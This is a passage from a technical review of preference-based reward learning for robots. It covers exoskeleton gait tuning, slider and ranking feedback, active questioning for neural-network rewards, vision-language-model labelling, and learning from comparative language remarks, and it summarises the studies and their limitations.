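With a positive λ, the software can keep a gait whose estimated utility is below b₁ if the estimate is uncertain enough. Suppose b₁ = 0 and λ = 0.45, the value used in the human trials. A gait with an estimated utility of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 scores 0.07, so the wearer may still have to try it. If answers about similar gaits reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, the score falls to −0.07 and the software drops the gait. A negative λ is more cautious, and can exclude even a gait with an estimated utility of 0.2 if its standard deviation is 0.6.

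In simulations with λ = −0.45, the method tried fewer bad gaits and predicted preferences inside the region about as well as it did without any restriction. But the wearer has to feel some bad gaits before the method can learn where they are, and it picks the first gait at random. Li and colleagues accept this because they regard an occasional bad gait as tolerable. Methods for settings where one mistake could be catastrophic use a much stricter rule.

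### Three wearers, 40 gaits each

Three people without disabilities tested the system, one with a lot of exoskeleton experience, one with some, and one with none. Each tried and graded 40 gaits, and could also compare each gait with the one before. The software learned from the first 30, less than 2% of the possible gaits, and predicted the grades of the last ten. The wearers did not know when this test phase began.

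Most predictions were within one grade of the wearer's answer, which is a lenient standard on a four-grade scale. Always predicting "neutral" would meet it unless the wearer answered "very bad". The researchers also left out any gait that they expected to be "very bad", to spare the wearers. The test could therefore reveal bad gaits that the model had wrongly accepted, but not acceptable gaits that it had wrongly ruled out.

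All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and the least pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Pelvis roll and step duration most influenced the predicted utilities of the two experienced wearers, while pitch most influenced the newcomer's. With only three people, this difference could easily reflect personal taste rather than experience. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions require trials with people who have paraplegia, for whom Atalante was built.

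### When people grade inconsistently

A common objection to ratings is that people use a scale differently from one another and from one day to the next. Li and colleagues list noisy grades as a limitation of their study. To grade consistently, a wearer has to remember every earlier walk, whereas to compare two walks she only has to remember those two. Her grades may also depend on her experience and on the order of the gaits.

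*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software toolbox that includes ROIAL, handles this by assigning a different amount of noise to each kind of answer. Comparisons get the least and grades the most. Suggestions, such as a request for a faster gait, fall in between because a wearer may find on trying the faster gait that she dislikes it. A grade therefore changes the estimates less than it would if the software treated it as exact. In the paper's simulations, each added kind of answer improved learning, though a program generated the answers from the same formulas that the learner assumed.

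Extra noise can reasonably represent random slips, but not every kind of inconsistency. Li and colleagues set the thresholds in advance, since estimating them during learning takes a lot of computation. As a result, if two people enjoy a gait equally but one rarely calls anything "good", the model will tend to estimate that the stricter person likes it less. The formulas also treat errors in different answers as independent. If a wearer becomes more generous as she gets used to the exoskeleton, the errors in her later grades will all be in the same direction, and the model will attribute part of that change to differences between gaits.

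### Recording how much better

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, address differences between people directly. A person watches two trajectories and moves a slider towards the one she prefers, further if she prefers it more strongly. Apart from random error, the model assumes that the slider position is

[R(A) − R(B)] / (α × δ)

with −1 and 1 as the ends of the slider. Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories, and α is the fraction of δ at which this person pushes the slider all the way. If δ is 10 and the rewards differ by 2, someone with α = 1 moves the slider to 0.2, while someone with α = 0.4 moves it to 0.5. The learner estimates α along with the reward weights, so it does not have to assume that the second person cares more.

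If α is known and the user sets the slider without error, any position short of either end narrows the candidate weights to a thin slice, rather than to half of them. Wilde and colleagues tested the slider with simulated users on a driving task with ten features. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, alignment with the true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a choice of "A", "B" or "about equal". The resulting driving improved much less, from 97% of the best possible reward with the choice to 100% with the slider.

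In two online studies, 18 and 14 people watched a Fetch arm serve a drink and answered ten questions in each format they tested. Models learned from slider answers were better at predicting people's later slider answers (p < 0.001). However, people did not rate the final trajectories significantly higher, and they found the three-way choice slightly easier (p < 0.01). Real slider positions were also noisy, so the researchers had to assume a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulations. They suspect their formula does not describe people accurately.

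### Separating several people's preferences

Sometimes the answers in one dataset come from people who want different things. The robot may not know who gave which answer, and one person's wishes can change, for example when a normally timid driver is in a hurry. *Rankings* can help separate the different rewards.

The usual model is *Plackett-Luce*, which extends the Boltzmann formula. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks her favourite, then her favourite of what remains, and so on. For three options,

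P(A, then B, then C) = e^R(A) / [e^R(A) + e^R(B) + e^R(C)] × e^R(B) / [e^R(B) + e^R(C)]

Suppose a robot can put a banana on shelf A, B or C, and a person assigns the three shelves rewards of 2, 1 and 0. She picks A first with probability 0.67 and then B over C with probability 0.73, so she gives the ranking A, B, C with probability 0.49. She gives the reverse ranking with probability 0.02.

Now a second person, with the opposite rewards of 0, 1 and 2, gives half of the answers. If the robot asks only for comparisons, each shelf beats each other shelf exactly half the time, so the data look the same as those from one person who doesn't care where the banana goes. Rankings let the robot tell the two situations apart, because B comes in the middle 51% of the time, whereas an indifferent person would put it there 33% of the time.

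In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) fit a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, which averages the probabilities for M people, weighted by the share of answers each provides. The learner estimates these shares and each person's reward weights. Three options per question were enough in the banana example, but a general guarantee needs more. With K options, the theory covers M rewards if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee for two people therefore requires rankings of six trajectories.

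Myers and colleagues tested the method online with 24 people who ranked lunar landings and 26 who worked in pairs on the banana task. For each question, the lunar lander participants received a random instruction, either to land softly or to stay in the air, which was not given to the learner. To reach the same predictive performance, choosing questions by information gain took about 35% fewer rankings than choosing them at random on the lander, and about 10% fewer on the banana task. These studies compared ways of choosing questions, so they do not show how much better rankings are than comparisons in practice. The method also requires the designer to specify the number of different rewards in advance.

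### Asking about one criterion at a time

Even a single judge can struggle to choose between two motions overall when one is faster and the other steadier. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask separately which of two motions of a simulated four-legged robot follows the commanded velocity better, which is more stable, and which is smoother. A neural network learns a score for each criterion and combines the scores in a weighted sum.

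A large language model gave all the answers, so the experiments provide no evidence about human teachers. The trained robots followed velocity commands as well as or better than robots trained with an expert's reward function on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. But the researchers set the weights by hand, giving smoothness a weight of 0.1 on flat ground and hills and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. Separate questions may be easier to answer, but unlike an overall comparison, they can't show how much speed someone would give up for a smoother ride.

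### Learning what the wearer values

ROIAL links a wearer's opinion directly to the exoskeleton's settings. If an engineer changes the device, the same settings may feel different, and the wearer may have to start again. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) instead learns two models. A *forward model* predicts how the settings affect the wearer, such as how much energy she uses. An *inverse model* infers from her comparisons of settings how much she values each outcome. After each trial of a new setting, the system measures the outcomes, asks her to compare the setting with the previous one, and updates both models.

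The forward model makes active learning harder because the software may pick a setting whose predicted outcomes would make an informative comparison, but the real outcomes may be different. The researchers' solution, *boundary lookahead*, calculates how the possible answers for each candidate setting would change both models. It then chooses the setting that should most reduce uncertainty across a group of other settings, those for which it is hard to predict whether the wearer would prefer them to the current one.

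Park and Collins have tested this only in simulation, with 30 artificial users. Each user was a set of randomly generated smooth functions that turned eight control settings into eight outcomes and the outcomes into one reward. The simulation contained no body or exoskeleton. To predict preferences with 10% error, the system needed about 958 random queries, 563 chosen by mutual information (another name for information gain) or 413 chosen by boundary lookahead. These two methods needed 41% and 57% fewer queries than random selection, well short of the tenfold reduction that Bıyık claims for active learning in general.

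At two minutes per query, 413 queries would take almost 14 hours of walking. But the test was demanding because it included pairs of outcomes that were almost equally good. For the closest pairs, even the simulated users would have chosen wrongly 24% of the time. For pairs with a clearer difference, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 queries, or less than two hours.

Noise in the settings, measurements and answers increased the number of queries needed, but it also increased the percentage that active querying saved. Both active rules avoid questions whose answers would be mostly noise. With the largest number of outcomes Park and Collins tested, mutual information needed more queries than random choice, while boundary lookahead still needed fewer.

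The users' functions were the same smooth type that the learner assumed, but three other types gave similar errors after 1,000 queries, between 6.4% and 7.7%. Leaving out an outcome that a user cared about did far more harm, while measuring irrelevant outcomes did little. Park and Collins therefore recommend keeping any outcome that has a moderate chance of mattering to the wearer.

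## Active questions for neural-network rewards and overlooked features

If a reward has three weights, a robot can draw a few hundred plausible combinations and look for the question that best distinguishes them. A reward that depends on dozens of joint readings, or on camera images, usually needs a neural network with thousands of weights, and plausible combinations are much harder to find. Methods that start from a demonstration also rely on what the person has already taught. If she concentrated on keeping the mug level and passed the laptop at varying distances, the robot may become confident that the laptop doesn't matter, and is then unlikely to ask about it.

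### Rewards with thousands of weights

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues pioneered neural-network rewards learned from human comparisons. The network scores each step of a trajectory, and the sum of these scores replaces R in the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot alternates between updating the network from new answers and practising to increase its score. *PEBBLE*, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, made better use of each answer by having the robot explore by itself before asking anything and rescore its stored experience as the reward changed. *SURF* later built on this by adding automatically labelled comparisons to the human ones, and *MRN* did so by using the policy's performance to adjust the reward.

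These methods still need many answers, and Zhou and Biyik (2026) argue in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that asking a person thousands of questions is often impractical. Choosing questions by information gain could help, but the calculation needs random draws from the robot's belief about the reward, which are hard to get when the reward is a neural network. Even a small network with 17 sensor inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, and a normal distribution over them needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. The true belief may also have many separate peaks, because very different weights can explain the same answers.

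The usual workaround is an *ensemble*. The software trains several networks on the same answers from different random starting points, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Each extra network adds to the training time, so ensembles typically have only five members.

Zhou and Biyik's method, *PreferenceEKF*, instead tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in the space of weights. It finds them by training one network on eight labelled comparisons and saving its weights at 200 points along the way. A standard matrix decomposition extracts the main directions in which the weights moved. The method then writes every candidate network as

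θ = θ* + A z

where θ* is the trained network's weights, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z says how far to move along each. The covariance matrix for z has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million.

An *extended Kalman filter*, a method that engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the belief about z after each answer:

new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability)

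The answer is 1 if the person picks A and 0 if she picks B. If she picks A, the difference between the answer and the network's prediction is 0.4 when the network gave A a probability of 0.6, and 0.05 when it gave A a probability of 0.95. The factor K is larger in directions where the belief is still uncertain and the prediction depends strongly on the weights. To choose the next question, the software draws 100 values of z, converts each into a complete network, and computes the information gain as before.

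The filter needs only the newest answer, whereas the competing methods retrain on all the answers. A run with active questions took 12 minutes, about a fifth of the ensemble's time. A method that samples the weights of the network's last layer took 13 hours.

### Did choosing the questions help?

Zhou and Biyik tested five methods on 12 simulated tasks with walking robots, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. A program answered 60 questions per run and gave the wrong answer 5 to 15% of the time. The researchers measured how well each learned reward predicted 3,000 other answers, and averaged this over the run so that faster learning earned a higher score.

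| Method | Source of the candidate rewards | Gain from active over random questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | Normal distribution along 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | Normal distribution around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | Random samples of the final layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
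| Dropout | One network with random weights switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Actively choosing questions helped the ensemble most and made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF. With active questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. With random questions, its score was only about 0.01 lower, so it was still ahead of the ensemble with active questions. In these tests, the method of learning from answers mattered more than the choice of questions.

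Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the rewards learned from active questions. All five methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward, so the better predictions did not lead to better policies either.

They also replaced the program's answers with crowd-sourced labels from real people. No method predicted these labels well, and none did better with active questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels mixed different people's preferences, which a belief with a single peak cannot represent. That is plausible, but they did not test the methods on one real person at a time, so ordinary human inconsistency could also be the cause. The evidence that active questions save effort for neural-network rewards therefore comes from simulated humans.

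### Finding what the teacher overlooked

A person demonstrating a task has to attend to several things at once and may neglect some that she cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detect neglected features from how much each feature varies across demonstrations. For example, if she always holds a mug within two degrees of upright but moves it past a laptop at distances of 10, 45 and 25 centimetres, she is probably controlling the tilt and probably not the distance.

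Features differ in how much variation counts as a lot. The researchers therefore simulate robots that optimise a feature and robots that ignore it, and record the spread of the feature's values in each case. They then use Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. A large language model helps exclude features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to an apple.

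The robot cannot tell from variation alone whether she forgot the laptop or doesn't care about it, so it has to ask. In this first version, it asked for more demonstrations, even though she had already found the feature hard to demonstrate. In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead.

Starting the questions from the belief that the demonstrations produced, as DemPref does, works badly here. The robot is already wrongly confident about the laptop, and its first questions go towards undoing the error. Merker and colleagues therefore edit the belief before the first question. They summarise it as a normal distribution over the weights and treat three groups of features differently:

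- For features that the person demonstrated consistently, such as tilt, they keep the estimate and its uncertainty.
- For neglected features, such as distance from the laptop, they discard the estimate and make all values equally likely, within the usual limit on the length of w.
- For irrelevant features, such as distance from the apple, they set the estimate to zero with a small uncertainty.

The language model judges each feature's relevance ten times, and the more often its answers agree, the smaller that last uncertainty is. Suppose the demonstrations give the tilt weight a standard deviation of 0.1, or a *precision* (one divided by the variance) of 100. If this is typical of the well-taught features and the model labels the apple irrelevant eight times out of ten, the apple's weight gets a precision of 0.8 × 100 = 80, or a standard deviation of 0.11.

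The robot then chooses questions by information gain, with no special rule for neglected features. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the laptop, so the most informative pairs pass the laptop at different distances.

### Telling the person what to look at

The robot can also introduce each question with an explanation, naming the feature it is uncertain about and asking the person to focus on it when she compares the two motions. The learner then assumes that she ignores everything else. It replaces the full reward in the choice formula with the part that comes from the neglected features, so tilt no longer affects the predicted answer.

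This makes her answers easier to interpret if she follows the instruction. Suppose trip A keeps the mug level but passes close to the laptop, while trip B stays clear of the laptop but tilts the mug. If she picks A because she can't ignore the tilt, the robot will conclude that she likes the mug near the laptop. Even if she does follow the instruction, the robot can't learn from her answers how much tilt she would accept to keep the mug away from the laptop.

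Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes, one with a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove and one with an arm carrying coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 combinations in all. The researchers compared the true rewards of the trajectories that each learned reward ranked highest.

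On average, editing the belief improved this score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain the paper reports, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the 20 combinations, when the teacher had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Suppressing only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading estimates. But when the software wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and the robot started with a worse reward.

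Explanations helped most during the first few questions. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked early and then declined. The neglected feature's weight kept growing, and because the length of w is limited, the other weights shrank. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, but they have not tested this.

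### Twelve people and a simulated mug

The researchers then recruited 12 people with an average age of 24, and did not report whether the participants had worked with robots. Each person used four versions of the system, with and without the edited belief and with and without explanations. In each version, they answered 20 questions about simulated motions on a screen, ten for a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten for one that had learned too little about keeping away from a person. Each participant gave 80 answers in total.

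Both changes improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each gave a similar benefit alone, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). With explanations, people found the questions easier (p = 0.002) and understood their purpose better (p = 0.026), and their reported workload fell from about 25 to about 17 on a scale of 100. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. One participant liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, while another preferred to be the one balancing the features.

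These results show that people can answer targeted questions, but the study left out the harder parts of the method. The participants gave no demonstrations; a program produced the faulty ones, and the researchers told the robot which feature it had neglected. They also told the participants that the robot should keep the mug upright and near the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. The study therefore measured how well people could convey a goal they had been given, which may be easier than working out and conveying their own preferences.

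Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of 12 other people who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm in the earlier study. Answering questions was much less physically demanding, at 3.8 out of 100 compared with 31.7 (p = 0.002). Overall workload did not differ significantly.

### Changing the scene as well as the motion

Sometimes no pair of motions in the current scene can reveal what the owner prefers. If a laptop is in a far corner, every sensible path avoids it, whether or not the owner minds the robot going near laptops. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot move the laptop in simulation and then ask the owner to compare motions in the new scene.

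For a given scene, the software draws many candidate weights from the robot's belief and keeps a varied subset. It plans the best motion for each candidate and computes the information gain of every pair. Each question therefore compares two motions that are sensible for people who want different things. An outer search changes the scene and repeats the process. Planning all those motions is slow, so the search uses a Gaussian process to predict which scenes are worth trying.

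Tung and colleagues tested this with ten simulated users on a lunar lander with adjustable wind, a table with movable objects, and a delivery robot on streets with changeable surfaces. The correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, respectively. Removing either the scene changes or the varied candidate weights made results worse. Picking scenes at random usually did worse than searching for them, except in the delivery task. There, random motions in random scenes were competitive, partly because those motions did not have to reach the goal.

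In one study, 25 people from a university campus each answered six questions per task. CRED's median correlation was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the delivery task. Random motions in random scenes gave 0.75 and 0.57. A third method, which based its questions on the average of the current belief and did not change the scene, gave 0.51 and 0.38. All these differences were significant except the one between CRED and random scenes on the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer.

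Like Merker and colleagues, the CRED researchers assigned the preferences. They told people to keep the robot arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, so they could compare the learned reward with a known one. The two methods address different problems. CRED began every experiment with all weights equally likely, so it never had to overcome a misleading demonstration. Merker and colleagues' robot can correct a false belief about the laptop, but only if its collection of motions includes some that pass the laptop at different distances. In their kitchen tests, few motions kept a knife clear of both a stove and a cat, which made it harder to teach the robot to balance the two.

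### Letting a vision-language model answer

Software can also spare people by answering most of the questions. *RL-VLM-F* used a large vision-language model, which takes images and text, in place of the human judge. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) consider such models accurate but slow and expensive. Their system, *ROVED*, builds on PEBBLE and leaves most of the judging to a smaller *embedding model*, which converts images and text into lists of numbers that it can compare.

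The embedding model scores each frame of a clip by how closely it matches a description such as "open the door". It adds up the scores and prefers the clip with the higher total. These labels contain many errors, so ROVED checks each one against the reward network it is training. If the embedding model prefers clip A and the reward network gives that answer a probability P, their disagreement is −ln P. Two thresholds decide what happens next, and the lower one changes during training. Suppose they are currently 0.7 and 3:

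| P | Disagreement | What ROVED does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | Accepts the label |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | May ask the *oracle*, a more reliable judge |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | Reverses the label |

The oracle's answers train the reward network and improve the embedding model. On robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50 to 80% fewer oracle labels. Reusing the improved embedding model on related tasks raised the total reduction to between 75 and 90%. But Ghosh and colleagues allow the oracle to be either a person or a large vision-language model, so using fewer oracle labels does not necessarily mean asking people fewer questions.

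Removing people altogether has worked less well. In *Preference VLM* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, a similar system needed up to 50% fewer human labels. But when the researchers used only the vision-language model's labels, the reward network learned the errors in them, and filtering out labels that conflicted with the network's predictions made the errors worse. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that vision-language models tend to be overconfident when choosing between two robot motions, which is a problem for any system that consults a person only when the software's confidence is low.

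These systems learn the preferences of whoever wrote the description, as interpreted by a model trained on other people's images and captions. Someone who wants a door opened quickly and someone who wants it opened quietly because a baby is asleep might both write "Open the door." *DAPPER* prompted the model to compare the robot's height and body angle with a reference, so the person who wrote the prompt had already decided what counted as better.

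ROVED's check does not solve this problem because it measures disagreement between two pieces of software, not uncertainty about what the owner wants. If both favour the faster of two trips with the mug, the owner is never asked, even if she would have chosen the slower one. Automatic labels are therefore better for learning what everyone wants, such as getting the door open, than for learning how a particular person wants the robot to open it. A system could use automatic labels for shared goals and save the person's answers for matters of taste, but it would have to tell the two apart.

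The same objection applies when built-in assumptions about a task reduce the training data needed. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) teach a vision-language reward model assumptions such as that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning right by the same angle. A model trained on comparisons needed about 670 to 13,500 of them, depending on the task, to match the results. However, the researchers had first trained the starting model on the true reward, and all four tasks had one correct reward for everyone. A rule that treats left and right as equivalent would make the mug robot ignore the preference of an owner who always sits on the left.

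### How well can large policies be personalised?

Vision-language-action models seem to offer a shortcut, since a person can put her preference in the instruction. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models follow such preferences, using a simulated benchmark with 312 tasks and 37 preferences. Some preferences concern the motion, such as keeping away from part of the table, and others concern a skill, such as placing a mug with its handle outwards. Others describe the user. For instance, if the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

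The benchmark scores task success and preference satisfaction separately. Satisfaction can be 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 in each trial, and is 0 if the robot fails the task. Of six existing policies, π0.5 did best without extra training. It completed 97.5% of tasks that came with a motion preference, but its average satisfaction was only 24.4%. The figures for skill preferences were 100% and 25%. When a description of the user changed which object or place was right, π0.5 succeeded only 19.1% of the time.

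Further training on demonstrations of the preferences raised average satisfaction to 82.5% in familiar scenes. When Li and colleagues rearranged the objects, satisfaction fell to 28.4%, although the tasks and preferences stayed the same. With a fixed number of demonstrations, covering more layouts helped more than recording more examples in each one. Adding demonstrations without any preference in the same layouts also helped, probably because the policy could more easily separate what the task required from what the user had asked for.

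Personalisation could also damage the policy's ordinary skills. After training first on standard tasks and then on preferences, π0.5 completed only 52.3% of tasks that came without a preference. When it trained on both together, it completed 91.0% of these tasks, but its success on tasks with motion preferences was 66.9%, compared with 90.0% after training on preferences alone. The mixed training did help with implied preferences, such as when the instruction mentioned that guests were waiting instead of asking for speed. Average satisfaction on these tasks was 70.1%, compared with 42.6% after training on preferences alone.

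The researchers, not users, produced the training data for these policies. They recorded one human demonstration of each skill, and a motion planner generated the rest, with more than 100 trajectories per task on average. Fifteen people rated how realistic the preferences were and gave an average rating of 8.35 out of 10, but they did not express preferences of their own. The results show what a policy can learn from a large, consistent dataset about a preference that someone has already put into words. An owner who gives thirty answers could not supply that much data.

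Policies that had learned two preferences separately satisfied both together in only 25% of trials. When a preference contradicted the task, they completed the task 33.3% of the time, followed the preference 29.2% of the time, and did neither 37.5% of the time. The benchmark does not test whether a policy can notice the conflict and ask which part of the instruction matters more, as a person probably would.

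## Comparative language: learning rewards from remarks such as "slower"

The preferences in LIBERO-PeRM came with the instruction, before the robot moved. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) point out in *From Words To Rewards* that criticising a result is often easier than describing a goal precisely. Someone who has just watched the robot carry the mug can say "move slower" or "stay farther from the laptop". These remarks, which ask for more or less of something than the robot just showed, are called *comparative language feedback*.

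Choosing between two trajectories can make the same complaint hard to express. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves quickly past fragile objects in one trajectory and slowly at a safe distance in the other. Whichever one a person picks, the robot can't learn from her choice what she disliked about it. The same team then published a way to learn rewards from remarks in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024).

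### Putting motions and remarks in one space

Before the robot can use "move slower", it has to learn which motions are slower. Yang and colleagues train it on pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a remark describing how B differs from A. The remark doesn't imply that either trajectory is better. "Move faster" fits any pair in which B is faster, even if the robot's future owner wants it to go slowly, so people with opposite tastes can use the same trained system.

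Two neural networks convert this data into embeddings (lists of numbers). One processes each step of a trajectory, and the average over all steps is the trajectory's embedding φ. The other, a pretrained language model called T5, converts the remark into an embedding ψ of the same length. Training adjusts the networks to reduce

loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is small when the step from A to B points the same way as ψ. After training, each trajectory is a point in a shared *latent space* and each remark is a direction in it. A second term in the loss keeps trajectory embeddings within a length of about 1 and remark embeddings close to a length of 1. As a result, the lengths can do little to distinguish "a bit slower" from "much slower".

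For two simulated robot arms, the researchers wrote short lists of remarks about features such as speed and height, and GPT-3.5 expanded them to 629 and 660 sentences. A program matched the sentences to pairs of simulated trajectories by measuring the features. The trajectory network received only camera images and the robot's own sensor readings. On new pairs and new sentences, the model matched the remark to the correct direction of change between the two trajectories 84.9% of the time for one arm and 82.9% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Without further training of T5, accuracy was 76.3% and 73.4%.

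### From a remark to a better motion

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, speed and distance from the laptop. (A real one has more, and its axes may not match anything a person would name.) The robot shows a trip at (0.6, 0.2), and its owner says "move slower", which corresponds to the direction (−1, 0). The robot has three other trips to choose from.

| Trip | Embedding | Change from the trip shown | Cosine with "move slower" |
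|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3) | (−0.5, 0.1) | 0.98 |
| B | (0.5, 0.7) | (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.20 |
| C | (−0.2, −0.4) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 |

The robot picks the trip whose change best matches the direction of the remark. Trip A is slower and keeps almost the same distance from the laptop. Trip C is slower still, but it also passes closer to the laptop, which the owner did not ask for. (The formula printed in the papers divides by the lengths of the two trajectory embeddings instead of the length of the change, so it isn't the cosine similarity that the text describes. Here it would pick C.)

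The owner can then comment on trip A, and the loop repeats. In simulation, Yang and colleagues ran this loop 100 times for each arm, with 15 remarks per run. The motions improved but remained worse than the best available. Each choice depends only on the latest remark, so a robot told to slow down and then to keep away from the laptop may speed up again. It can also end up alternating between several good trips.

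### From remarks to a reward

A learned reward lets the robot take all the remarks into account. For each remark, the method adds ψ to the embedding of the trajectory shown, which gives the embedding of an *imaginary trajectory*. In the example this is (0.6, 0.2) + (−1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.2), a slower trip at the same distance from the laptop. The robot never has to perform it, because the reward r is a neural network that takes an embedding as its input. The method treats the remark as a comparison that the imaginary trajectory won:

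P(imaginary preferred to shown) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

The owner could have said something else, so the method assumes that she would like the change she asked for more than the alternatives. It draws other remarks from a stored list, constructs an imaginary trajectory for each, and trains the network to score the trajectory for her remark above the others.

The table shows how "move slower" changes the probabilities of three candidate rewards that start out equally likely. Each reward is a weighted sum of speed and distance, and the only alternative remark is "stay farther from the laptop", with direction (0, 1).

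| Owner | Weights | Slower beats shown | Slower beats farther | Belief from the first comparison | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a slow trip | (−2, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Worries about the laptop | (−0.5, 2) | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Is in a hurry | (2, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The first comparison nearly rules out the hurried owner but hardly separates the other two, who both like slower trips. The second separates them, because an owner worried about the laptop would probably have mentioned it. Yang and colleagues' software trains one network to make these probabilities high for all the remarks so far, instead of tracking a list of candidates. In their simulations, combining both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

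### How much more can a remark say?

If a person can ask for more or less of three features, she has six possible remarks, so each remark can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two trajectories. She also has to watch only one trajectory.

Inferring what the owner cares about from the feature she mentions can go wrong, because her choice also depends on what was wrong with this trip. If the trip already stayed well clear of the laptop, an owner who worries about laptops might also say "move slower", and the calculation in the table would wrongly indicate that speed matters more to her. With a weighted sum, the starting point also cancels out of the formula, so "slower" has the same effect whether the trip was very fast or already fairly slow. A neural network can learn that slowing down eventually stops helping, but only if the owner has also commented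 on slow trips.

### Choosing which motion to show

Yang and colleagues picked the trajectories at random. In the extended journal version, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, chose them by information gain. The calculation needs a model of how people choose remarks, and this one does consider what was wrong with the trip. It gives each remark a probability proportional to

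ψ · (φ* − φ)

where φ is the trajectory shown and φ* is the best one for that person. A remark is therefore likelier if it points towards the motion she wants.

Criticism of a motion with many faults may reveal little about what the owner wants. Suppose one possible owner's ideal trip is at (−1, 0), which is slow, and another's is at (0, 1), which is far from the laptop. If the robot shows a trip at (0, 0), the first will say "slower" and the second "farther", so the answer provides one bit of information. A trip at (0.6, −0.6) is too fast and too close to the laptop for both owners. The first says "slower" with probability 1.6 / 2.2 = 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27, so the answer provides only 0.15 bits. (The example leaves out remarks that point away from the ideal trip, for which the printed formula gives negative values.)

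To make the calculation manageable, Hirota and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of the latent dimensions. They use this model only to choose the trajectories, and then train a neural-network reward on the remarks.

### Simulated remarks

In the simulations, one robot arm picked up a cube near a bottle, and another pressed a button. A program simulated five different people for the first task and three for the second. The program was most likely to mention a feature that had a large weight and was far from its ideal value. With random trajectories, the robot learned to predict these people's preferences faster from remarks than from comparisons, and choosing the trajectories actively sped up learning further. When the robot learned from comparisons, its predictions kept improving, but the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest got worse.

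Hirota and colleagues also tried two methods that measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks. The simpler active method predicted preferences best in both tasks. It found good trajectories slightly faster in the button task and about equally fast in the cube task.

The simulated people's preferences depended only on the features the researchers had used to write the training remarks, and their sentences came from the same expanded lists. They never asked for anything the system had not been designed to represent, but a real owner might.

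### Remarks from 20 people

In the studies with people, a WidowX arm had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over a pan on a stove. The researchers trained the latent space on trajectories and sentences about speed, distance from the pan, and success with the spoon. They then recorded 32 more trajectories for participants to judge.

Ten people first used the improvement loop, each making up to ten remarks. They gave the experience and the speed of adaptation good ratings, but some were satisfied much sooner than others. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 32 trajectories did not always include the one a person wanted.

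The same ten people then taught the robot a reward twice, once with 20 remarks and once with 20 comparisons. Half of them started with remarks. After every five answers, they rated the best trajectory under the reward learned so far. Over the whole session, these ratings were higher with remarks (p < 0.05), although the average with remarks fell between the fifth and tenth answers, perhaps because the group was small or because people were more lenient at first. At each rating, people had watched half as many trajectories with remarks as with comparisons.

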